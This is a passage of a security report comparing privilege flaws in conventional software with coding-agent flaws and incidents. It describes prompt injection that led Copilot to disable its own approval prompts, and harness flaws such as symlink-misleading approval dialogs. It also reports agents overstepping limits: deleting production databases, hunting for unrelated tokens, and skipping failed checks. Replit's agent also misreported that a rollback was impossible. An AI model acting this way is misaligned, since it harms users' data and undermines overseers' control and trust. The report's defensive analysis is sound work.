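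MITRE also gives the number of KEV entries for each type, and its *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025) continues the ranking from 26th to 40th place. The CWE types match the five classes in this table only approximately, because the catalogue groups flaws mainly by the programmer's mistake rather than by how someone gains authority.

| Class | Closest CWE type | Rank in 2025 | CVEs in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
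| Admin-equivalent permissions | CWE-266, incorrect privilege assignment | 26 | 0 |
| Admin-equivalent permissions | CWE-732, incorrect permission assignment for critical resource | 38 | 0 |
| Writable configuration | CWE-829, inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source | Below 40 | Not given |
| Missing authorisation checks | CWE-862, missing authorisation | 4 | 0 |
| Missing authorisation checks | CWE-863, incorrect authorisation | 17 | 4 |
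| Missing authorisation checks | CWE-306, missing authentication for critical function | 21 | 11 |
| Misleading paths | CWE-22, path traversal | 6 | 10 |
| Misleading paths | CWE-59, link following | Below 40 | Not given |
| Standing excess authority | CWE-269, improper privilege management | 29 | 4 |
| Standing excess authority | CWE-798, hard-coded credentials | 35 | 2 |
| Standing excess authority | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges | Below 40 | Not given |

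Missing authorisation rose from ninth place to fourth, but MITRE counts no KEV entries for it, compared with eleven for missing authentication, which ranks much lower. MITRE doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a function with no login is open to anyone on the internet, while a missing authorisation check often helps only people who already have an account. CVE records and KEV entries may also cover different software, because even an obscure product can receive a CVE, while attackers have more reason to target widely used products.

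Attackers used the `sudo` flaw to gain root access, but its type is outside the top 40 in the 2025 ranking. The flaw itself wasn't counted because its record appeared four weeks after the ranking period ended.

OWASP's list has an advantage over the CVE counts because it reports how many applications were tested as well as how many had flaws. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on data about more than 2.8 million applications, contributed mainly by security companies. OWASP counts an application once for each type of weakness, whether it occurs four times or 4,000 times. It combines these figures with scores for how much harm the flaws do and how easily attackers can exploit them. OWASP chose eight of the ten risks from this data and the other two from a survey of practitioners.

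Broken access control ranks first on OWASP's list. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had at least one of the category's forty types of weakness. Cryptographic failures rank fourth despite being slightly more common, at 3.80%, so the ranking isn't based on frequency alone. Security misconfiguration, at 3.00%, rose from fifth place in 2021 to second, which OWASP attributes partly to software's behaviour depending increasingly on settings.

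MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*, which is based on a draft of the list, includes missing authorisation, path traversal, link following and the confused deputy under broken access control. It also includes sensitive information in code comments, which has little to do with excess permissions. It omits improper privilege management, execution with unnecessary privileges and the type of flaw found in `sudo`. The 3.73% figure therefore describes missing authorisation checks and misleading paths better than the other classes, and it also counts unrelated flaws.

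Standing excess authority and admin-equivalent permissions appear more clearly in the three-year-old advisory by NSA and CISA. It lists ten common misconfigurations, including poor separation of user and administrator privileges, weak access restrictions on shared drives, and poor handling of credentials. The agencies drew these from work that included simulated attacks, reviews of settings and responses to real intrusions. CISA's assessment teams alone had examined more than 1,000 network enclaves (separately protected parts of networks) in government and private organisations.

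The advisory doesn't rank the ten mistakes or report how many networks had each one, and the agencies don't describe the networks they assessed as a random sample. Its examples come mostly from Windows and Active Directory because many of the assessments involved those systems. The evidence supports the claim that these mistakes were common in large organisations in 2023, including some with mature security programmes.

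### What the records leave out

Local misconfigurations seldom receive a CVE. A CVE record identifies a flaw in a product so that everyone who uses it can respond, usually by installing an update. If one company gives too many people access to a certificate template, adds an unnecessary member to the `docker` group, or leaves an old password on a shared drive, other customers don't have the same flaw and the vendor has nothing to repair. Admin-equivalent permissions and standing excess authority result largely from such local choices, so their low positions in MITRE's ranking are weak evidence of how common they are.

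The number of recorded flaws also depends on how much researchers look for them. Li and colleagues built a tool that combines a language model with conventional code analysis, and used it to find 24 previously unreported privilege flaws in 25 open-source applications. On a smaller set of applications with known flaws, 81% of the tool's reports were correct and it found 85% of the flaws. The 25 applications aren't a random sample, so the result doesn't give a general rate, but it shows that an application can have no recorded privilege flaws because nobody has searched it well enough.

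MITRE gives this problem too little weight in its scoring. It scores rarely discovered weaknesses low, reasoning that a mistake developers aren't making doesn't belong on the list. But developers may be making such mistakes often without anyone noticing.

Missing authorisation checks are especially likely to escape automated tests. A scanner can detect that a page opens without a login, but finding the flaw in Mall4cloud requires knowing that changing a role is a privileged action and who should be able to do it. OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly covers what the industry can test automatically, and that a new kind of test may take years to work at scale, so it uses the survey of practitioners to compensate.

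The number of flaws recorded under a type depends partly on how analysts classify them. Improper privilege management fell from 15th place in 2024 to 29th in 2025, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives a change in method as the likely reason. Through 2024, MITRE counted many specific types under the broader type above them, but in 2025 it counted each type separately. Improper privilege management then had 219 CVEs. With the more specific types included, it would have had 633, probably enough to stay in the top 25.

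The quality of the classification also varies. In 67% of the records, the organisation that published the CVE chose the flaw type itself, up from 53% a year earlier. MITRE asked publishers to check 9,468 records with vague or doubtful types, but received answers for only 2,459, and reviewed some of the others itself. It also notes that publishers with many records may classify flaws in their own way, but it didn't examine how much this affected the ranking. The rise of missing authorisation from ninth to fourth may therefore reflect new flaws, more searching, different labels or a mixture.

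KEV avoids some of these problems because it lists only flaws that have been used in attacks. But investigators must first discover the attack and identify the flaw. An intruder who logs in with a password from a shared drive may leave no evidence of either, since the system's logs show a valid account using its own permissions.

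## Vulnerability records: the same flaws in coding agents

Public vulnerability records for coding agents include flaws that closely resemble the writable configuration, misleading paths and missing checks found in conventional software. Most of these flaws were in the harness. Admin-equivalent permissions and standing excess authority are harder to find in the records, both for coding agents and for conventional software.

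Most CVE records include a severity score from 0 to 10. The publisher calculates it using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) by answering set questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account and whether a user has to do something first. The score rates what an attacker could achieve and doesn't account for how often anyone has tried. Records for coding agents use CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0, and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

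### An agent that could turn off its own permission prompts

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, could create and change files in the project folder without asking the user. That folder could also contain a settings file, and one setting turned off every permission prompt. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, explains that the agent could therefore change this setting itself and then run shell commands without asking. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of the editor included it on Windows, macOS and Linux.

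Permission to edit project files was therefore equivalent to admin access within Copilot. VS Code treated the settings file as a record of the user's wishes, but it should have first made sure that the agent hadn't written it.

An attacker without an account on the developer's machine could start the attack by placing text in a source file, web page or bug report. The attack required a developer to use Copilot on that content and the model to treat the text as an instruction.

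Published accounts disagree about which CVE number belongs to this flaw. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, give CVE-2025-62222, but the evidence points to CVE-2025-53773. The CVE Program's official record for that number, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), links to Embrace The Red's post, and its publication date of 12 August 2025 matches the month of Microsoft's fix. According to OpenCVE's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft didn't reserve CVE-2025-62222 until 8 October. That number covers a flaw in the Copilot Chat extension with a score of 8.8.

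The official record gives the settings flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.8 and classifies it as command injection (CWE-77), in which a program lets unsafe input become part of a command. A search of the CVE data for privilege flaws by weakness type would therefore miss it. The record doesn't mention approval settings. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12, although Embrace The Red demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a separate product. CISA noted no known exploitation when it assessed the record on 13 August.

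Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in its August updates. According to the post, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also reported the flaw, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it too. If several people found it within months, it probably wasn't hard to find.

Other files in the project folder posed the same problem. The agent could write to the file that defines a project's tasks or add MCP servers, and either change could lead to commands running. Using several agents in one folder adds a further risk, because one agent can edit another's settings. Parisel's argument about influence between agents covers this case, in which each agent's own permissions may look correct.

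Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve each edit before the agent makes it. That would have prevented this attack, but it would also mean many more prompts. The usual remedy for writable configuration is narrower and keeps approval settings where the agent can't change them. Such protections can have flaws too. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed one that let an attacker bypass VS Code's protections for sensitive files. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62453* classifies it under CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists VS Code versions before 1.105.0 as affected.

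### Project files that took effect too early

Unlike the attack on Copilot, which worked only if the model followed planted text, three flaws in Claude Code did not depend on the model's behavior, because the harness itself acted on files in a repository. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe in *Caught in the Hook* how they found these flaws for the security company Check Point. Claude Code lets a repository include settings so that everyone on a team works the same way. Anyone who can change the repository can also change those settings, and reviewers tend to examine them less carefully than code.

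A hook is a setting that makes Claude Code run a command automatically at a fixed point, such as the start of a session. When a developer opened a new folder, Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder's files and said that it might execute files "with your permission". That wording suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything, but it ran the project's hooks as soon as the developer accepted.

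Anthropic fixed this by changing the warning. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's advisory, which says the old text didn't make clear what accepting allowed. According to the advisory, then, the mistake was the unclear warning, not the decision to run project files after the user accepted. Donenfeld and Vanunu give a GitHub advisory number for this flaw but no CVE.

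The next flaw, CVE-2025-59536, involved MCP servers. To start a local server, Claude Code runs a command that the repository can supply. After the report about hooks, Anthropic had added a clearer warning about such commands. But Claude Code also had settings that approved a project's servers in advance, and it accepted those settings from the repository. The repository's settings could therefore approve its own commands, which ran before the developer had time to read the warning. Anthropic's fix makes servers wait for the user's approval, regardless of the repository's settings.

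In CVE-2026-21852, a project's settings could change the internet address where Claude Code sends its model requests. Claude Code sent the first requests before the developer had answered whether they trusted the folder. Those requests included the developer's API key, a secret string that gives access to a paid account, so anyone who controlled the new address could collect it. Claude Code now sends no requests until the developer has agreed to trust the folder.

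| Flaw | What the product trusted | CVSS score | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Approval settings that the agent could write | 7.8 (version 3.1) | 29 June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Code hooks, no CVE given | Project commands, after an unclear warning | 8.7 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | A project's approval of its own MCP servers | 8.7 (version 4.0) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
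| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | A server address chosen by the project | 5.3 (version 4.0) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

The score for the hooks flaw comes from ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team. For the other two Claude Code flaws, NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) and *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* repeat scores from GitHub, which published the records. The NVD pages list version 1.0.111 as the fix for the MCP flaw and 2.0.65 as the fix for the key-theft flaw.

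The low score for the stolen key looks doubtful. GitHub rated the direct effects as low and the effects on other systems as none, but Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could let an attacker read and write files that colleagues had stored in a shared online workspace. On a team that uses such a workspace, one developer's key gives access to much more than that developer's machine.

Donenfeld and Vanunu tested the flaws on their own machines and reported no attacks on real users. Check Point benefits from publicity about such flaws, but Anthropic's advisories and fixes confirm the main findings.

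Other parts of Claude Code's start-up sequence had the same weakness. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) reports that versions before 1.0.39 could run a project's Yarn plugins before the user had accepted the trust dialog. This affected machines with version 3.0 or later of Yarn, a program that installs packages for JavaScript projects. Fixing these flaws one at a time can leave others in place. A harness that read nothing from a project until the user trusted it would avoid most of them.

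### Similar records for Cursor, Codex and Zed

Liu and colleagues list several more cases in which settings or other project files changed an agent's behaviour or led to commands running. These include CVE-2025-54130 in the code editor Cursor, CVE-2025-61260 in OpenAI's Codex and CVE-2025-55012 in Zed. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes the Zed case as a flaw in the agent panel's permission checks, which Zed has since patched.

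In Cursor 1.7 and earlier, a project could also supply rule files, which hold standing instructions for the model. Cursor loaded these files automatically, and combined with permissive settings, they could cause commands to run (CVE-2025-61592).

Liu and colleagues give most of these cases a sentence or less, and they appear to have the wrong number for the Copilot flaw. Their list is reasonable evidence that several vendors had to correct similar mistakes, but weak evidence about the details of any one case.

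Two of their Cursor examples are closer to missing checks in conventional software. Cursor lets users keep an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. Before version 2.3, it didn't apply the list to shell built-ins, which the shell carries out itself without starting another program, so these commands could run even if the list was empty (CVE-2026-22708). As in Mall4cloud, the product had a check, but it covered too little.

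The other example, CVE-2025-61591, concerns identity. When Cursor 1.7 or earlier connected to an untrustworthy MCP server through OAuth, a widely used method for giving one service limited access to another, an attacker could impersonate the server and send commands that might run with all the user's permissions. The agent accepted commands without reliable proof of which server had sent them, whereas in conventional cases of missing authentication, a server usually fails to check who is calling.

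### GhostApproval and the wrong name in the dialog

In July 2026, the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, a study of how coding agents handle symbolic links. Wiz reported variations of the same flaw in all six products it tested: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf.

In Wiz's tests, a repository contained a link that looked like an ordinary project file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere in the user's account. When the agent edited the apparent project file, it changed the sensitive one. The products relied on the name in the repository when they should have checked where the link led before deciding whether to allow the edit.

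UnRAR unpacked files on a mail server without asking anyone. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked the user before making the edit, but their dialogs showed the link's name and not its target, a problem the UnRAR flaw didn't have. Wiz therefore assigns two weakness types, CWE-61 for following the link and CWE-451 for a user interface that misrepresents critical information.

The other three products changed the file without asking first. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf offered to undo or reject the edit afterward, while Augment showed no dialog at all. Augment also followed links when reading, so it could reveal the contents of a credentials file in the chat.

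| Product | What the user saw | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option after the edit | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May in language server 1.69.0; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Claude Code | The link's name before the edit | 14 February | Rejected on 15 February |
| Augment | No dialog | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged on 24 February; no fix by publication |
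| Cursor | The link's name before the edit | 27 February | Fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549, published on 5 June |
| Google Antigravity | The link's name before the edit | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May; decision on a CVE pending |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the edit | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June; no fix by publication |

Wiz lists the flaw as high severity in Amazon Q Developer, disputed in Claude Code and critical in the other four, but gives no numerical scores. It also sells software that detects this kind of attack, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Even so, Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the behaviour, which shows that they considered it worth correcting.

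Anthropic disagreed that it was a vulnerability. It replied that the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit, so the case fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. Wiz answers that approval means little when the dialog shows the wrong file.

Anthropic's argument has some force. Once a user trusts a folder, Claude Code may run the hooks in it, so a malicious project can do harm without a symbolic link, and adding one may give an attacker few new options. But Claude Code still asks about individual edits, and the user can't judge an edit without knowing which file it will change, so the threat model doesn't justify a misleading dialog.

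In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the link's target as a configuration file for the user's shell, yet the dialog showed only the harmless-looking name. The models in Amazon Q Developer and Augment also recognised the problem, but the edits went ahead. A model's recognition of a problem gives no protection unless the harness acts on it, so the more dependable fix is for the harness to resolve the link itself.

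The two companies also disagree about what Claude Code did at the time. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user. The original warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, but neither company explains the discrepancy.

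Wiz recommends that agents resolve links before showing a prompt, warn when a target lies outside the project, and never write to disk before the user approves.

A related flaw affected the trust dialog. Git lets a developer have several working folders for one repository, and a file in the repository's data records the location of the data they share. Claude Code used this file to decide whether the user had already trusted the folder, but didn't check its contents. According to Corgea's *Claude Code*, a malicious repository could put a previously trusted location in the file, skip the dialog and run its hooks immediately (CVE-2026-40068). The attacker had to know or guess such a location, which makes this flaw harder to exploit than the earlier ones.

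### What is old and what is new

Many of these mistakes would be familiar to someone who maintains `sudo` or an archive program. A project file that approves its own MCP servers is like a user's settings file that `sudo` reads as root. GhostApproval uses the same trick that worked on Tymshare's compiler. The main Claude Code flaws didn't depend on a language model, and any editor that ran a project's commands at start-up could have had them.

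Ordinary text can now set off the flaw. In the Copilot case, planted text could lead the model to change the approval setting and then use the permissions it gained. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Windsurf (CVE-2025-36730) in which file names became part of the model's prompt and could act as instructions, causing the model to send data to an attacker.

Planted text doesn't work on every attempt. Liu and colleagues tested 314 malicious instructions on Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102, using five real codebases. In each test, they put an instruction in a rule file, gave the agent a normal programming task and recorded which commands it ran. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Both versions predate many of the fixes described here, so current rates may be quite different. Embrace The Red also found that instructions hidden from the user often failed, and that models commonly refused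 them.

Attackers can usually exploit a conventional flaw, such as the one in `sudo`, every time the conditions are right. If text can trigger the flaw, a better model may reduce the number of successful attacks without removing the weakness. An instruction that the model doesn't recognise as malicious can still succeed if the agent can write to its own approval settings, whereas a fix in the harness works however the model responds.

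Liu and colleagues also found that removing terminal access wasn't a complete solution, because the agent could put harmful operations into source code that the developer would later run.

Agents also create a security boundary inside a single user account, whereas most boundaries in conventional systems lie between accounts. Nobody regards it as a flaw if a text editor can rewrite its own settings, because the user could make the same change. But in a coding agent, the same kind of setting separates what the user has approved from what the program may do.

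### Excess authority without a CVE

Expert lists cover problems that CVE records leave out. OWASP's list for agentic applications includes identity and privilege abuse, and its list for applications built on language models includes excessive agency. Salomon and colleagues summarise the causes of excessive agency as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. OWASP's lists reflect expert judgement and don't show how many agents have these problems.

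Salomon and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Bluebear, argue that organisations need to track excess authority even when no product has a defect. Their main example comes from an anonymous company where three developers on one team had turned off approval for individual commands because the prompts slowed them down. The developers' machines also held credentials for production databases.

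During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. In both cases, the developer had recently created the table for temporary use and planned to rebuild it. The company's review found both deletions authorised and harmless. But none of the company's controls distinguished temporary tables from important ones before the agents acted, so an agent working on another task could have deleted an important table.

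No vendor could have issued a patch for this. Each component worked as designed, and neither the disabled approvals nor the database credentials would have been as dangerous alone. Salomon and colleagues propose a record for such combinations, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. An exposure qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It lasts beyond a single event.
- It applies to a kind of task that people approve or routinely expect.
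- The agent can cause an effect with serious consequences.
- That effect goes beyond what the agent was meant to do, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to govern the agent's authority.

The example illustrates the idea but, as Salomon and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't establish prevalence or causation. They reconstructed it from agent settings, session records, database logs and a later review, none of which they have published. They have a commercial interest in persuading companies to track such exposures.

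The paper's argument isn't specific to agents, since local misconfigurations of conventional software seldom receive a CVE either. The paper also acknowledges that it offers a way to manage known weaknesses, not a new type of weakness. It makes a stronger case for agents when it explains why tracking individual actions is inadequate. The same access can lead to a deleted table in one session and a copied credential in another, so a rule that detects one command may miss the other.

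The definition also requires judgement about which effects are serious and which tasks people expect, so two reviewers might disagree. A strict reviewer might find that a large share of agents with shell access and a developer's credentials qualify. A company could then have almost as many records as agents, and the total would be little help in deciding which agents needed attention first.

Some excess authority comes from a standard's design rather than a company's settings. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are folders of instructions and optional scripts that teach an agent a particular kind of work. Approving a skill once gives it lasting trust. A skill can declare what it needs, but the standard doesn't require products to enforce the declaration, so the same skill may run in a sandbox on one product and with all the user's permissions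 on another. Without a binding statement of what the skill requires, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the sandbox is narrow enough.

The earlier ChatGPT plugins show that this was a choice. OpenAI required each plugin to list its operations in advance and reviewed it before publication. Plugin code ran on the provider's servers. These restrictions made plugins harder to write and less flexible, and OpenAI withdrew them in 2024 after low adoption. Skills are more flexible, but unlike plugins they have no reliable list of permissions to compare with the task.

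Counts of agent CVEs are hard to interpret. GhostApproval affected six products, but Wiz's report gives CVE numbers for only two of them. The Claude Code hooks flaw received a high score and a GitHub advisory, yet its finders list no CVE. The weakness type recorded for the Copilot flaw doesn't show its connection to permissions. A vendor that investigates reports and publishes advisories may also appear less secure than one that leaves reports unanswered.

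Whether a behavior counts as a flaw depends partly on what the vendor has promised. Anthropic treated the execution of hooks as a vulnerability because the dialog didn't explain it, and addressed the problem by adding an explanation. A product whose vendor clearly states that it gives a project broad authority may therefore have fewer recorded flaws than one whose vendor promises narrow limits and occasionally fails to enforce them.

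The team with access to production databases would count no CVEs, no security incidents and two deletions. Salomon and colleagues would record one exposure covering three agent configurations. They would close it only after someone had tested all three and confirmed that changes to the structure of production databases were either blocked or required separate approval. Installing the latest version of the agent wouldn't provide that evidence.

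## Incident reports: damage done with permissions the agent already had

In the best-known coding-agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, the agents used permissions or credentials that somebody had given them or left within reach, so the damage didn't depend on a flaw in the harness. Excess authority of this kind rarely receives a CVE, so most of the evidence comes from customers' posts, vendors' replies and news reports.

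### Replit's production database

In July 2025, SaaStr.AI founder Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's instructions. NDTV describes the project as a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no further changes, but it deleted data from the live production database.

The agent did the damage using write access to live data, which it had while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted this in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Lemkin chose to use the agent, but the access seems to have come from Replit's design, because the service did not yet automatically separate development and production databases.

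Masad announced that Replit was introducing this separation. He also promised a better rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, and a mode in which users can plan changes with the agent without risk to live code. The freeze appears to have been only an instruction to the model. Removing the agent's write access would have enforced the freeze regardless of what the model did.

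Nobody publicly disputed the cause, but the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In a later post, quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The agent also explained its behaviour, and Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model writes such an explanation after the event, and the text may have little to do with what caused the action. Since the agent was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check, its account of its own motives deserves even less trust.

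### The AWS outage and Kiro

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a customer-facing system. The Financial Times reported that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, but the public accounts don't identify the issue.

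According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that AWS's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS didn't require a second person to review their changes.

In its public reply, Amazon rejected the newspaper's explanation and attributed the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. According to The Stack, Amazon also said the engineer's role, the set of permissions under which the work ran, was broader than expected. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon mentioned other safeguards in its reply but didn't say whether it had narrowed the role.

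These accounts conflict less than the argument over blame suggests, because both describe an agent that acted with too much authority. Amazon is right that a person using the same role could have deleted the same environment. The role made the deletion possible, but according to the Financial Times's sources, it happened because an agent chose to do it and nobody checked. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder, but its public reply includes no figures to test this.

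The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon agent. Amazon at first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event happened elsewhere in the company, but the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Readers can't check either side's evidence. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon also has a commercial reason to defend Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon sells subscriptions to the agent and had set an internal goal of 80% weekly use.

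### The PocketOS token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder gave the fullest account of what followed in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

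When the agent encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Railway accepted the token and took nine seconds to delete the volume, which contained the production database. Nobody at PocketOS had requested the deletion, and Railway's API didn't require confirmation.

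PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. Both companies contributed to the excess authority, PocketOS by leaving a long-lived token on a developer's machine and Railway by issuing it with far more authority than managing domains requires. Crane writes that Railway's process for creating tokens gave him no warning of the extra authority.

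He also claimed that every Railway token was "effectively root", with no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts part of this. Abdelwahab writes there that customers could already limit a token to one workspace (a team's shared area), one project, or one environment within a project. The token in this case had account scope, the broadest available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

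Crane appears to have been right about limits by operation. Railway's *Public API* lists account, workspace and project tokens, and describes none that can manage domains but not delete storage. Only OAuth access, which is meant for outside applications, depends on permissions the user approves. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access to that workspace. A token created for one small job can therefore be an admin-equivalent permission, like membership of the `docker` group.

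The harm was serious but less permanent than it first seemed. When Crane wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, the most recent backup he could recover was three months old. Rental companies had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, according to Abdelwahab, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

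Railway's main repair, announced in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), was to give customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API, as they already could in the web dashboard. This limits the damage if the customer notices in time, but it doesn't reduce anyone's authority, because a token with account scope can still order the deletion. Railway also promised to reconsider how it presents the choice of token.

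Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. This would reduce an agent's authority. Abdelwahab goes too far, however, in claiming that a predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". An agent can misuse a permitted tool, and as long as a powerful token remains on the same machine, an agent with a shell may be able to use the token instead.

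Crane also blames Cursor. He says its built-in instructions and his project's rules both told the agent not to take destructive actions unless asked. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### Anthropic's log of harms and near misses

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and it published examples in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the post that introduced the feature. In a later post, Anthropic described three actions that auto mode's classifier had blocked inside the company. The published descriptions of several logged incidents don't make clear whether the agent succeeded.

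| Task or situation | What the agent did or tried to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from the remote repository | Harm |
| Not given | Uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster | Harm, though Anthropic reports no misuse of the token |
| Not given | Attempted migrations on a production database | Not stated |
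| A task stopped by an authentication error | Searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens | Not stated |
| "Cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name | Not stated |
| A software release that failed a preliminary check | Tried again with an option that skips the check | Not stated |
| An upload to an internal drive that failed | Tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site | Blocked |
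| A long session, task not given | Tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors | Blocked |
| A request to set up read-only billing access | Chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account | Blocked |

In the older post, Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions, such as using a credential the agent happened to find, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test one. The PocketOS agent was certainly overeager in this sense. It may also have made an honest mistake, since it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, although such explanations are weak evidence. A limit on permissions blocks the action in either case.

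The search for other tokens after an authentication error closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. Both cases support the claim that a blocked agent may look for another route. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its agents had likely carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such a case, credentials and network paths are as much a part of an agent's boundary as the files it can open.

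### Would narrower permissions have prevented the damage?

Narrower permissions would have helped if *d*, the permission the agent used to do the damage, was outside N(t), the set of permissions the task needs. An administrator could then have removed *d* from the grant and the agent could still have finished its task. If the task needed *d*, removing it would also have stopped the work.

Replit is the clearest case. Developing an application requires a database to test against, but it doesn't require permission to delete customers' live data. If Lemkin's application used a single database for both testing and live data, as Masad's repair suggests, Replit would have had to create a second one before it could take away the agent's access to the first. But during the freeze, the agent's task required no changes, so read-only access would have been enough even with a single database.

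At PocketOS, the staging task didn't require the domain token. If the agent had been unable to read the file that contained it, this deletion would not have happened in this way. The developer could have blocked access to the token by using a sandbox that restricted reading as well as writing, or by moving the token off the machine.

It is less certain that a narrower token would have prevented the deletion. A token limited to the staging environment could not have reached production. But PocketOS wanted the token to manage its services' web addresses, probably including the production service's. It would then have needed a token for the production environment, and Railway's documentation doesn't state whether such a token can delete a volume. If it can, the narrowest suitable token that Railway offered might still have allowed the deletion. A token that could only manage web addresses could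 not have deleted the volume.

In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, Railway customers discuss the missing option to limit a token's access. One reply explains that tokens should inherit the access of the user they belong to, so a company might partly limit a token by creating a user with a lesser role. Another customer asks for read-only tokens to use with AI agents.

It isn't public whether the agent in the AWS case needed permission to delete anything to make the repair. Amazon described the role as broader than expected, which implies that someone had intended a narrower one, and a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented this outage. But if the repair required replacing part of the environment, the agent needed some permission to delete. AWS could have limited that permission to the affected part, or required a second person to approve the deletion.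 The peer review it introduced is for cases where the permission is necessary but the decision to use it is wrong.

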